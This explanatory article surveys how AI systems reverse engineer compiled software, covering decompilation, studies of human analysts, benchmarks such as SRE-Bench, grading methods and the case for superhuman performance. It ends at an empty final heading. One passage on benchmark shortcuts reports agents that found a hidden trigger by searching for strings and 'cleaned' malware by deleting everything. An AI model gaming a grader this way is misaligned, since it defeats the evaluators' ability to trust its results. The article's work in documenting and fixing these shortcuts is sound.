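# How well AI reverse engineers compiled software: the benchmarks, and the case for superhuman performance

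## What compiling a program removes, and what reverse engineers recover

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does, and how it is organised, from its compiled form alone. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions and data for a particular kind of processor. Most commercial vendors ship only the binary, as do router makers and malware authors, so anyone else who needs to know how such a program works has to start from the binary. People have done this for decades with specialised tools. Language models can now do some of it too, and researchers have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to measure how much.

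### One function, before and after

An imaginary machine controller has a function that adds up a list of sensor readings and ends the program if the total is over `MAX_LOAD`, a limit the programmer has set elsewhere at 5,000.

```c
/* Stop the machine before the bearings overheat. */
void check_load(const int *readings, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += readings[i];
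    if (total > MAX_LOAD) exit(3);
}
```

In the binary, this becomes a run of bytes beginning 85 F6 7E 1B. The listing below shows roughly what an optimised version looks like as instructions for an ordinary desktop processor. Another compiler would produce a somewhat different sequence. Short names such as `eax` and `rdi` stand for registers, the processor's small storage slots. The notes after the semicolons are explanations and are not in the binary.

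```
sub_1180:
    test   esi, esi           ; is the count zero or less?
    jle    loc_119F           ; if so, go to the return
    movsxd rsi, esi
    lea    rdx, [rdi+rsi*4]   ; address just past the last reading
    xor    eax, eax           ; total = 0
loc_118D:
    add    eax, [rdi]         ; add the reading at this address
    add    rdi, 4             ; move on four bytes
    cmp    rdi, rdx
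    jne    loc_118D           ; repeat until the end address
    cmp    eax, 1388h         ; 1388 in hexadecimal is 5000
    jg     loc_11A0
loc_119F:
    ret
loc_11A0:
    sub    rsp, 8
    mov    edi, 3
    call   exit
```

The compiler has replaced the counter `i` with an address that moves forward four bytes at a time until it reaches the end of the list, which takes less work per reading. It has also moved the final test. An empty list can never exceed the limit, so the code skips the comparison in that case and returns at once.

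A decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something like C, would typically give this:

```c
void sub_1180(int *a1, int a2)
{
  int *v2;
  int v3;

  if ( a2 > 0 ) {
    v2 = &a1[a2];
    v3 = 0;
    do
      v3 += *a1++;
    while ( a1 != v2 );
    if ( v3 > 5000 )
      exit(3);
  }
}
```

The decompiled code has lost the comment, which was the only mention of bearings, and all the programmer's names, including `MAX_LOAD`, which is now a bare 5000. The `for` loop has become a `do` loop with a check in front of it. The types look intact, but the decompiler had to infer them from the four-byte steps and the kind of comparison, and it could not recover the `const` that marked the readings as read-only. In a larger function, where the data sits in records with several fields, the inference fails more often and the output fills up with arithmetic on addresses. *DecompileBench* (Gao,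 Cui and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of decompilers, lists typical cases, such as `v4` where the programmer wrote `buffer`, or `8` where the source had `sizeof(long)`.

Compiling preserves the function's behaviour, so the two versions do the same thing for any list of readings. The constants 5000 and 3 survive, as does the call to `exit`, which ends the program. An analyst can tell from these that the function is some kind of safety or sanity check, but nothing in it shows that the numbers are loads on a machine. To learn that, the analyst has to find the code that calls the function and see where the list comes from. In a real program, that means tracing it through hundreds or thousands of functions that look much like this one.

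### Disassemblers, decompilers and debuggers

A disassembler produces the instruction listing. On desktop processors this takes more than a table lookup, because instructions vary in length and can have data between them, so the disassembler has to work out where each one starts. A decompiler goes further and tries to rebuild variables, types and loops. Gao and colleagues explain that decompilers rely on rules and heuristics, and that the quality of their output varies a good deal from one product to another.

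IDA and Ghidra are the two dominant reverse engineering packages. IDA is a commercial disassembler from Hex-Rays, and its decompiler is also called Hex-Rays. Ghidra is a free package from the Research Directorate of the US National Security Agency (NSA). It handles many processor types, and users can work in it interactively or write scripts to drive it. Gao and colleagues compared six conventional decompilers on functions from 130 real programs, and Hex-Rays ranked first and Ghidra second.

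Reading code in this way, without running it, is static analysis. Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching what it does. A debugger such as GDB pauses the program at a chosen instruction and shows what the registers and memory hold, while a tracer such as strace records each request to the operating system. Analysts usually switch between static and dynamic analysis because each can miss what the other reveals. Running the controller under GDB would show the actual readings, which aren't in the code. But if the machine were lightly loaded during the run, the program would never reach the call to `exit`, and an analyst would have to read the code to find it.

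### Symbols, linking and optimisation

How hard a binary is to read depends partly on how the vendor built it, and three of the vendor's choices matter throughout the research.

Compilers can leave symbols, the names of functions and variables, in the file. Vendors often strip them before release, which makes the file smaller and reveals less to outsiders. If the vendor had kept them, the listing above would begin with `check_load` instead of `sub_1180`, a label the disassembler made up from the function's address.

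The name `exit` survived because of dynamic linking. The function is in a shared library, a separate file that many programs use, and the operating system needs the name to connect the program to the library when the program starts. Static linking copies the library's code into the binary instead. If the vendor then strips the symbols, `exit` becomes another numbered function, and the analyst has to pick out the code that matters from a lot of unlabelled standard library code.

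Compilers optimise programs by rewriting them to run faster. The example shows mild optimisation. A compiler may also copy a short function into each place that calls it, so that `check_load` would no longer exist as a separate function, or rearrange a loop to handle several readings at once. Gao and colleagues report a 36.11% drop in the functional correctness of Hex-Rays's output at the aggressive setting `-O3`.

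*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes optimisation and linking as the classical obstacles to manual reverse engineering. It introduces SRE-Bench, a set of 262 binaries for testing AI systems. The set includes most of its programs in all eight combinations of the three choices, to measure how much harder each choice makes reverse engineering.

### Obfuscation and protection

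The losses described so far are side effects of making programs small and fast, but some vendors and many malware writers also make their binaries hard to read on purpose. Obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing its behaviour. Protection is a broader term that covers any measure that hinders analysis. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a results page from a company that evaluates models, describes the main types: control flow that no longer decompiles into readable code, text and code that stay encrypted until the program runs, packing (which hides the real program inside a wrapper), and checks for debuggers and tracers. Together they hinder static analysis by making the decompiler's output worse, and dynamic analysis by making what analysts observe in the running program less reliable. A protected `check_load` would still end the program with code 3 when the readings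 passed 5,000, but the number 5,000 might not appear anywhere in the file.

Games companies make their programs hard to reverse engineer to slow down cheating and copying, and malware authors do it to delay analysis by antivirus companies.

### Who needs the work done

Malware analysts are the most obvious group. When a company finds an unknown program on its network, it needs to know what the program changed, what it sent out and how to remove it, and it can't expect to get the source code from the author. People who decide whether a router, camera or industrial controller is safe to install have a similar problem with its firmware, the software built into the device. Security reviewers also look for flaws in ordinary closed-source software, sometimes for the vendor and sometimes for a customer who wants an independent check. In all these cases, as Spence and colleagues point out, people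 have to understand the program before they can answer questions about its vulnerabilities or patches.

Other uses have little to do with security. A company that wants its product to work with someone else's may need to learn an undocumented file format or network protocol. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), Accolade had disassembled Sega's game cartridges to find out what its own games needed to run on Sega's console, and a US appeals court held that this was fair use. Businesses and public bodies also still run old programs after the source code has been lost and the people who wrote them have left, and someone has to work out what those programs do before replacing them.

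The five types of program in SRE-Bench are network protocols, firmware, games, file formats and malware. Spence and colleagues chose them to match the main categories in a survey of reverse engineering discussions on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

### How much of it there is

Spence and colleagues open with figures on scale that other writers are likely to repeat, so the figures are worth tracing to their source.

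Spence and colleagues state that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the wild come from vendors that do not release source code. Vals AI gives the base as 1,635 entries, which makes about 760 flaws. The entries come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. The catalogue gives the vendor, the product and a description of each flaw, but has no field for whether the source is public, so Spence and colleagues presumably divided the vendors into open and closed themselves. Some vendors are hard to classify. Microsoft publishes the source of some products but not of Windows, and it accounted for 350 entries, nearly 24% of the total, in a tally for 2025 in UZCERT's *CISA KEV catalog expands sharp increase in actively exploited vulnerabilities in 2025*. Classifying Microsoft differently would change the percentage substantially,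 so the figure supports only a rough estimate of around half, depending on which vendors count as closed.

*Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-days in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 of these flaws, which attackers used before a patch was public. Of the 90, 43 targeted enterprise software and appliances, whether or not the source code was public. That is a little under 48%, and about half of the 43 were in security and networking products. Spence and colleagues cite Google for a slightly different claim, that more than 48% targeted proprietary enterprise software.

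The other headline number, about 732,000 new malicious samples a day, comes from the introduction to *A Deep Dive into the VirusTotal File Feed* (2023), by van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues. They spent a year collecting reports from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through up to 70 antivirus engines. But their results section gives a daily average of 580,000 new files that at least one engine flagged, or 823,000 counting files that VirusTotal had seen before. In the same group's earlier preprint, *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), the corresponding averages are 515,000 and 732,000. The number in the introduction therefore seems to be left over from the preprint, where it covered all flagged files and not just new ones.

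The data is also old, since the averages for flagged files cover December 2020 to November 2021. A detection by just one of 70 antivirus engines is also weak evidence that a file is malicious. About a third of the files in the feed were not Windows programs, and many of those were web pages, scripts or PDF documents. The order of magnitude is still about right, though. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the antivirus company detected 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before.

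Human analysts do not take apart half a million programs a day. Van Liebergen and colleagues could assign 62% of samples to a known malware family on first sight, from the antivirus labels alone. Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2019), in *A close look at a daily dataset of malware samples*, noted that a security company can collect more than a million unique files a day, that automated systems process them, and that only a tiny number ever reach a human expert. The daily count measures how many files arrive, and these figures don't show how many of the rest would be worth examining closely if doing so took little effort.

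### Language models with the same tools

A language model by itself takes in and produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or steps. For reverse engineering, the commands run the same tools that people use. Each agent in SRE-Bench works in an isolated environment that contains the target binary, Ghidra, GDB, strace, the disassembler radare2 and several other tools, all of which it runs from a single command line. Given the controller program, an agent might decompile `sub_1180` with Ghidra, search for the functions that call it, run the program under GDB to inspect the readings, and then submit an answer for automatic scoring. Vals AI found that models used disassembly and decompilation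 in nearly every run, whether they scored well or badly, and concluded that access to tools does not explain the difference between strong and weak models.

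## What studies of human analysts show about the labour

Reverse engineering is slow work for people, even with a disassembler, a decompiler and a debugger. In an experiment by Yakdan and colleagues, people took 39 minutes on average to answer common malware-analysis questions about snippets of decompiled code under 150 lines long (cited in Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019, *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*). Few researchers have recorded how people spend that time. The most detailed evidence comes from interviews with experienced analysts, an experiment that tracked which piece of code each person was reading, and a contest in which people had to recreate the source of small programs exactly.

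### How analysts work through a program

Votipka and colleagues interviewed 16 experienced reverse engineers. Of the 68 people who answered their screening survey, they considered only the 42 who had at least three years' practice and rated their own skill at three or more out of five. Each participant picked a program they had recently reverse engineered, reopened the tools and repeated the original steps on a shared screen, while an interviewer who had done the job professionally asked about each decision. Three showed a practice puzzle instead because their real work was confidential. The sessions averaged 70 minutes, but the original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks. The researchers could therefore see the order of the work and the reasons for it, but not how long each part had taken.

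All 16 analysts followed the same pattern, which began with an overview of the program. They didn't know how it was organised, so 15 of them listed its text strings and its calls to library and operating-system functions, looking for anything relevant to their goal. The call to `exit` in the previous section's machine controller would be one such clue. Next they scanned the promising functions, without reading them closely, for patterns they recognised, such as a constant from a well-known algorithm. This gave them specific guesses, which they tested, usually by running the program and checking memory at a chosen point. They used the results to refine their guesses, then returned to scanning, and repeated these steps until they had what they needed.

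### The volume of code

Most of the skill Votipka and colleagues saw went into limiting how much code the analysts had to read. The researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines of code line by line. When one participant had no better lead, they started with the largest functions. Another skipped any function that the program used in a hundred places, assuming the compiler had added it as an error check.

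*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of selective reading. The study used a web-based disassembler that showed one basic block, a short run of instructions with no branches inside it, and blurred the rest. Participants moved the mouse to choose which block to read, so the site could log what each person looked at and for how long. They had to work out what would make each of two programs, with 146 and 207 lines of C source, print a success message. One was a small server that printed it when a third client connected, and the other printed it when given a sorted list of at least four numbers. About 40% of the blocks had no bearing on the answer. Seventy-two people solved both puzzles, in 272 hours altogether.

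The 33 experts took an average of 92 minutes to solve both puzzles, and the 39 novices took 340. This comparison is partly circular, because Mantovani and colleagues used solving time to define the groups. They classed as experts everyone who finished within 172 minutes, the slowest time among people who said they reverse engineered binaries "often" or "usually". The gap is still wide when people are grouped only by how often they said they reverse engineered binaries. The least frequent group averaged 301 minutes, the next two groups averaged 233 and 86, and the three people who did it daily averaged 40.

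Experts read less of the code. The median expert never opened 24 of the 155 blocks, compared with 6 for the median novice. Experts also dismissed 22% of blocks after a single look of under two seconds, against 7% for novices. Mantovani and colleagues count this ability to ignore irrelevant code among the main differences between experts and novices, but it can't explain most of the difference in speed. The median expert skipped only 18 more blocks than the median novice, or 12% of the total. In the second program, both groups spent a little over 8% of their time in functions unrelated to the solution, and novices took between 2.7 and 5.7 times as long as experts in every function, relevant or not.

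The length of a block also correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with the time people spent on it. Mantovani and colleagues found 20 blocks that slowed down several novices but not the experts, and 16 of those had fewer than six instructions. Typical obstacles were an unusual instruction or a reference to a data structure in memory.

In a 200-line program, then, analysts spend most of their time understanding code that matters. In a large program, choosing what to read would matter far more than it did in the puzzles, because nobody would read it all. The experts got through 353 lines of source in 92 minutes, and at that rate 100,000 lines would take about 430 hours. The experiment gives no way to estimate how much more the choice would matter.

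### Names, types and notes

Of the 16 participants in Votipka and colleagues' study, 14 renamed variables as they went, 14 took notes, and eight rebuilt data structures from the way the code used them. These steps are meant to make the listing easier to read. An analyst who realises that the function `sub_1180` checks a load can rename it, which makes every call to it elsewhere easier to understand. Working out the right name takes understanding, but typing it in, fixing the argument types and repeating this for the next function is clerical work, and a binary may have thousands of functions.

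How much time annotation takes or saves is unclear. In the experiment by Mantovani and colleagues, experts wrote more comments than novices (24 against 11 on average) and renamed more variables (19 against 7) and functions (12 against 2), but none of these had a statistically significant link to performance. The researchers suspect that annotation helps only in larger programs. That is plausible, since the larger of their two programs had just 14 functions, few enough to remember without labels.

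### Keeping track

One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study said that when he followed a variable through a series of changes, he could usually hold two operations in his head and would write down anything beyond that. Fourteen of the 16 participants had to transfer information such as memory contents manually between the disassembler and the debugger, and four kept the two windows side by side to make this easier. Experienced engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) described similar trouble managing their hypotheses, organising their results and reporting what they had found.

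The reading logs show that analysts often returned to blocks they had already read. Experts made 1,368 block visits on average, or about nine for each block in the two programs, and novices made 4,326, or about 28. Forgetting is one possible reason, but readers also return to a block after following a function call, and because of the blurring, every quick check of an earlier instruction counted as a new visit. Novices also had far longer sessions, and the two groups moved between blocks at about the same rate per minute.

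### Dead ends and slow experiments

Analysts also spend time on code that turns out not to matter. One participant told Votipka and colleagues that he had gone down long "rabbit holes" because he hadn't checked basic facts about how the program was built. Another typical waste of time is working through a function before finding that it is a standard library routine with public documentation. Neither Votipka and colleagues nor Mantovani and colleagues counted dead ends, and the interviews probably understate them, since a person re-enacting a solved problem already knows which approaches failed.

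Experiments also take effort, mostly to set up. Thirteen of the 16 participants tested guesses by running the program. This is easy on an ordinary desktop computer, but a program from a router or a camera needs an emulator, software that imitates the device. A participant studying the firmware of a cheap camera decided that this would take too long and read the disassembly instead. Nine participants read code line by line either because it was short and simple or because running it was too much trouble. When an experiment is hard to set up, people read the code slowly instead, so they spend the time reading rather than waiting.

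### When an experiment takes two seconds

*Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 24-hour online contest in which people could test their guesses with almost no effort. The contest had 23 binaries, each built from 14 to 152 lines of C, C++, Go, Rust or Swift. Contestants had to write source code that compiled to exactly the same instructions as each binary. After each attempt, the website compiled the code with the original compiler and settings and highlighted every difference, usually within two seconds.

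The contest's 188 participants guessed often, submitting 35,530 attempts. The average edit changed five lines and improved the match by 1.5%. Of the edits that Burk and colleagues could classify, 82% affected a single function. The researchers treat each attempt as a hypothesis about how the programmer wrote the function, which makes the contest a fast version of the loop that Votipka and colleagues described.

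Ninety-one of the 188 people (48%) matched at least one program exactly, or 57% of the 159 whose code compiled. Only one program had no exact match. These figures understate the task's difficulty, because a single match on a beginners' puzzle was enough to count. The 139 teams made 329 exact matches, more than half of them in C, out of a possible 3,197 (23 programs for each team).

Burk and colleagues report solving times as shares of the total rather than in hours. About 70% of the successful solvers got the program's behaviour right, as judged by hidden tests, well before their compiled instructions matched the original. They spent 60% of their time getting the behaviour right and 40% trying to make the compiler produce identical output. The second stage took 27% of the time in C++ and 51% in Rust.

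The unsolved program, which drew a fractal in text characters, illustrates that second stage. The top two teams passed all its tests and matched at least 90% of its instructions. The leading team had handled one small record slightly differently from the original, which changed how the compiler assigned registers. Both teams resorted to trying one variation after another, and neither found the answer.

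### Repetition and insight

Some of this labour is repetitive. Analysts copy addresses from one tool to another, enter names and write down intermediate values many times, though they already know how to do it. Burk and colleagues think software could also take over part of the matching work, such as reordering variable declarations until the memory layout is right.

Choosing which function to open, seeing what a loop is for and forming a new guess after one fails may often depend on experience rather than fresh reasoning. Fifteen of Votipka and colleagues' participants formed their guesses by recognising a similarity to something they had seen before. Mantovani and colleagues found that novices had some of their worst delays relative to experts on a function that only checked that its input was a number. They attributed the difference to experts having seen such code many times.

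*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the human studies to divide a reverse engineering puzzle into eight stages. It labels four as actions, which leave a mechanical trace such as a run of the disassembler, and four as insights, which depend on comprehension. But it draws the line to suit the scoring of AI agents, so writing a program that computes the answer, for example, counts as an action although it can take plenty of thought. Nobody has timed ordinary reverse engineering in a way that separates routine work from insight. The 60/40 split in the contest comes closest, but its second part is reproducing a program instruction for instruction, which most analysts never have to do because they only need to understand it.

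### Small programs and volunteers

The evidence is thin for practical reasons. Professional reverse engineers are expensive and hard to recruit, so *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* (Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues, 2026) examines how far students can stand in for them. Software can log every keystroke and screen, but *reAnalyst* (2024) found that working out by hand what the analyst was doing at each moment took too long for large experiments.

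The participants were volunteers, and many were not professionals. Mantovani and colleagues recruited students from three universities and players from leading teams in capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, where people solve security puzzles to recover a hidden string. Most of the contestants Burk and colleagues surveyed were students or hobbyists. The solving times also exclude people who gave up. Only 72 of the 95 people who responded to Mantovani and colleagues completed both puzzles, and the times from Burk and colleagues' contest come only from people who reached an exact match.

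The conditions were also unusual. Mantovani and colleagues provided no debugger, decompiler or list of strings, so their participants couldn't begin the way 15 of the 16 interviewees did. Burk and colleagues left function names in their binaries, so participants had less naming to do. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied people working with and without language models. They provided a decompiler, but again used two puzzles and allowed only static analysis.

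Most importantly, the programs were tiny. Only the interviews covered full-sized software, and their only timings are the participants' own estimates of how long their original jobs had taken.

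## Why answers can be checked, and the argument for superhuman gains

Studies of human reverse engineers stay small partly because researchers have to recruit experts and interpret what they did. Tests of AI systems avoid most of this work. A researcher compiles a program from its source code, gives the model only the binary, and keeps the source as the ground truth, or known correct answer. An automated grader then scores the model's submission. The same setup can also train models, which is the main reason to expect AI to become unusually good at reverse engineering.

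### Answers from the compiler

In *LLM4Decompile*, Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a family of models to turn machine code into C. They compiled each function at four optimisation levels, from none to aggressive, and paired each version with its source, giving up to four training examples per function. After removing duplicates, they had 7.2 million examples that compiled and another set of 1.6 million that also ran.

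Producing training pairs from whole projects takes more effort. For *Decompile-Bench*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,961 open-source projects and extracted about 100 million functions from the output. They had to modify the compiler, because their chosen settings didn't take effect in many projects, and write an algorithm to trace each compiled function back to its source. The projects contained only about 5 million source functions, and much of the remaining compiled code was duplicates or trivial helpers from shared libraries. The researchers kept 2 million pairs. Compilers can produce unlimited training pairs, but the variety in those pairs still depends on how much different source code people have written.

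### From similar text to identical bytes

Suppose a model receives the binary of the machine controller and returns this version of `check_load`:

```c
void check_load(const int *readings, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) {
        total += readings[i];
        if (total > 5000) exit(3);
    }
}
```

The model guessed the programmer's names but moved the comparison inside the loop. The original adds up all the readings and then compares the total with 5,000, while the model's version compares the running total with 5,000 after every reading. Whether grading catches this change depends on the kind of check used.

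Text similarity is the weakest check. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The faulty function scores very well, while a conventional decompiler's version, with its `v3` and `do` loop, scores much worse although it behaves correctly. *Decaf* (2026) uses edit distance only as a rough guide to how much the output would help a human reader, and checks behaviour separately.

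Successful recompilation shows only that the output is valid code, and the faulty function also recompiles. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) tested language models that revised Ghidra's output for functions from real projects. The strongest model raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. When a conventional decompiler can't resolve something, it tends to leave a visible placeholder, which often prevents compilation. A model is more likely to fill the gap with clean C that may be wrong, and an analyst is less likely to notice the error.

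Re-executability is the share of decompiled functions that compile again and pass the original's tests. Tan, Tian and colleagues formally define the ideal version, in which a decompiled function *d* is correct when *s*(*x*) = *d*(*x*) for every possible input *x*, where *s* is the source function. In practice, a grader can only try a finite set of tests. The first four rows below would be a sensible set for `check_load`, and they include a total exactly at the limit.

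| Readings | Total | Original | Model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | returns | returns |
| 1200, 800, 2500 | 4,500 | returns | returns |
| 5000 | 5,000 | returns | returns |
| 3000, 2500 | 5,500 | exits with code 3 | exits with code 3 |
| 6000, −2000 | 4,000 | returns | exits with code 3 |

The model's version passes all four tests but fails on the last row, which nobody thought to test because loads are rarely negative. If a badly calibrated sensor reported a negative value, the rebuilt controller could stop a machine that the original would have left running.

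Researchers run such tests in several ways. The 2026 survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* mentions one group that submitted decompiled code to LeetCode, a website that marks solutions to programming puzzles. Gao and colleagues object that tests of inputs and outputs miss other effects, such as changes to data that several functions share. They put each decompiled function back into its original program, ran the program on stored inputs, and compared how often each branch went each way.

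A byte match is a much stricter check. The grader recompiles the recovered source and accepts it only if the resulting machine code is identical to the original. The faulty `check_load` fails because its comparison now sits inside the loop. Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues point out in *Evolving Byte-Equivalent Decompilation from "Big Code"* that a match guarantees all the original's behaviour, intended or not. But the check rejects a lot of correct code. In Burk and colleagues' contest, the two leading teams passed every test on the fractal program without ever achieving a byte match. The check also needs the original compiler and settings, and it doesn't reward clear code. In a passage quoted on Willison's weblog, Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, wrote that a good match should also look like something a programmer of the period would plausibly have written.

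A hidden behavioural grader tests what a solution does, so the agent doesn't have to recover the original source. In one type of SRE-Bench task, an agent receives a program that compresses files into an unknown format and has to write a decompressor that restores them exactly. The agent can't access the original files and gets no feedback during the attempt. For a single function, a byte match is stronger evidence than any such test. But the hidden grader covers a whole program, in which the agent must first find the relevant code, and it accepts any solution that works. It can still miss errors in behaviour that its designers didn't test.

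### Counting several attempts

A model may give a different answer each time it tries a problem, so many benchmarks report pass@k, the estimated share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced a steadier one. The tester makes *n* attempts at a problem, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates:

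pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. The tester then averages the result over all the problems (*PythonSaga*, 2024).

Suppose a model gets three attempts right out of ten. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten, and 21 of those pairs contain two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. For pass@5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, which gives 92%. A simpler estimate of pass@2 uses the 30% success rate directly, giving 1 − 0.7², or 51%. This estimate is too low on average because it amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be picked twice.

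The same ten attempts thus score 30% at *k* = 1 and 92% at *k* = 5. The higher figure is the useful one when a correct answer can be recognised easily, as with a byte match, because an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. An analyst with five conflicting accounts of an unknown program still has to work out which to believe. The best results on SRE-Bench have the same problem.

### Contamination, shortcuts and weak tests

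Contamination means that a test program, or something close to it, was in the model's training data. Spence and colleagues argue that this is a bigger problem in reverse engineering than in many other security tests, where a leak matters mainly if it includes the exact answer. Someone who recognises a binary as a version of a well-known compression tool already knows its purpose and roughly how it is organised, which is much of what an analyst would otherwise have to find out. In their experiment, a lightly altered public program was far easier for models than one written from scratch.

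Tan, Tian and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by including about 60,000 functions from 121 projects created in 2025. This works only for models whose training data is older than the projects. Spence and colleagues wrote their programs from scratch and don't release them. That protection lasts longer, but it took more than 5,000 hours of expert work. Recognizing familiar code is useful in real work, because real programs contain plenty of public library code and an analyst who spots it saves time. But it distorts a score when the benchmark is meant to represent software nobody outside the vendor has seen.

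Shortcuts let an agent earn credit without doing the analysis a task is meant to require. An early version of one SRE-Bench program contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching for strings. In the malware tasks, where an agent has to write a clean-up tool, one shortcut was to delete everything. Spence and colleagues found such problems by running agents on tasks still in development. They removed the text and made the malware grader check that harmless files survived. Human analysts also begin by searching for strings, so what counts as a shortcut is partly a judgement about realism. A string search is fair if a real target would plausibly contain the same clue.

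Weak tests accept wrong answers. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) notes that a function that just returns a simple value can pass some of the test sets in ExeBench, a collection of real C functions with example inputs and outputs. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* looked for further errors by fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of inputs automatically. Across eight systems, 4.9% of the decompiled functions that had passed every supplied test behaved differently from the original on some new input, and the worst system's rate was 13%. These figures are lower bounds on the true error rates, since fuzzing also tries only some of the possible inputs.

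*Faultless* (2026) introduces a program that tries to prove that two functions are equivalent. On ExeBench, the program reached a verdict on 606 functions that had passed their tests, and proved 525 of them equivalent to the original. It didn't prove the other 81 (13%) equivalent, but some of those may still be correct, because in some cases the program lacked information about the surrounding code.

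Re-executability is still useful despite errors of this size. A score of 60% would mean about 57% of functions were right at the average error rate in the fuzzing experiment, and about 52% at the worst system's rate. But the rate differs between systems, so a system may lead by a few points because the tests missed more of its errors.

### The case for superhuman gains

Several writers have each made part of the argument that AI should surpass human reverse engineers, though most were writing about other tasks. The most general part is verifier's law, which the AI researcher Jason Wei describes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds,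 many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed.

Decompilation has most of these properties. The website in Burk and colleagues' contest usually scored an attempt within two seconds, and showed the percentage of matching instructions as well as a pass or fail. Close tracking is the property most in doubt, because of weak tests.

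Wei's evidence is weaker than the law's confident wording suggests. He observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few of them to compare with the successes. The law also gives no date and does not specify which tasks are solvable.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a case closer to reverse engineering. They expect AI companies to train models by having them copy existing software and checking whether each copy behaves identically to the original. Software is abundant, but they concede that good tests take substantial engineering effort. Their company, Mechanize, builds training tasks of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the prediction. Their tasks come with a detailed specification,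 which a reverse engineer rarely has.

In TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026), Julio Franco applies the argument to old games. A byte match gives an agent a pass-or-fail test that it can run repeatedly for hours without supervision, and Franco thinks this explains much of the recent progress. He also credits volunteers who had spent five or six years on many of the same games before AI finished the last part.

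Automatic scoring can improve a model during training as well as guide it while it works on a task. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models this way, sending compiler errors, crashes and failed tests back to the model so that it could revise its answer. In one example, a function should have filled a list with 3, 5, 7. The model's first attempt was readable and compiled without errors, but it produced 3, 7, 9. After receiving the failed test result, the model corrected the formula. *RL Decompiler* (Hytopoulos) recompiled the model's output and based the reward on how the resulting instructions compared with the original's. This needs no source code, so in principle any binary with a known compiler could be used for training.

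The rest of the argument is that AI agents have practical advantages over people. An agent doesn't get bored with renaming variables or checking the hundredth function, and its operators can run many copies at once. Spence and colleagues ran 16,768 attempts in the part of their study without a spending limit, while one of the larger human studies, by Mantovani and colleagues, had results from 72 people. Models have also been trained on text about far more libraries, file formats and processor types than any one person has read about. That should help them with the unusual instructions that slowed novices in Mantovani and colleagues' experiment, and with recognizing familiar patterns, which experienced analysts rely on.

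### What "superhuman" could mean

These advantages support different claims. One is that machines do the same work equally well in less time or for less money. Running many copies for long periods could be enough for that, even if a model analyzed each function no better than a competent analyst. To test this claim, researchers would have to measure how long people and machines take to produce results of equal quality on the same binaries.

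A stronger claim is that machines are more accurate than the best experts. If a model solves a problem in ten minutes that takes an expert ten hours, and both get it right, the result is evidence of greater speed but not greater accuracy. Testing accuracy requires problems that experts get wrong even with plenty of time and their usual tools, and reliable answers for marking both. The comparison must use top experts rather than students or hobbyists.

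Superhuman performance could also mean finishing jobs that no team would attempt, such as closely examining each of the hundreds of thousands of malicious files that antivirus companies receive each day. For such jobs there may be no human result to compare against, so the evidence has to be the finished work and some way to check it. Lower cost could be enough to make some jobs happen. Many owners of old software would not pay an expert for the roughly 430 hours that 100,000 lines might take. If the same job cost a few hundred dollars, some would go ahead, even if the machine made more mistakes than a good analyst.

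### Names and intentions

One objection is that the binary often doesn't contain what the analyst wants to know. Manhas (2026) notes in a student poster on decompilation that many different source programs can produce the same machine code. A function that added up prices and stopped at 5,000 could compile to the same bytes as `check_load`, so no analyst, however skilled, can recover the name `MAX_LOAD` or the comment about bearings from those bytes alone.

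People face the same limit, and they work around it by guessing from context, such as an error message elsewhere in the program. Models can learn to do this too. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for choosing names close in meaning to the programmer's, even if they weren't identical. So nobody can recover the original source with certainty, but models could still become better than people at guessing it. The objection does weaken the argument from automatic checks, because closeness in meaning is a much vaguer standard than a test result.

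### Undecidable questions

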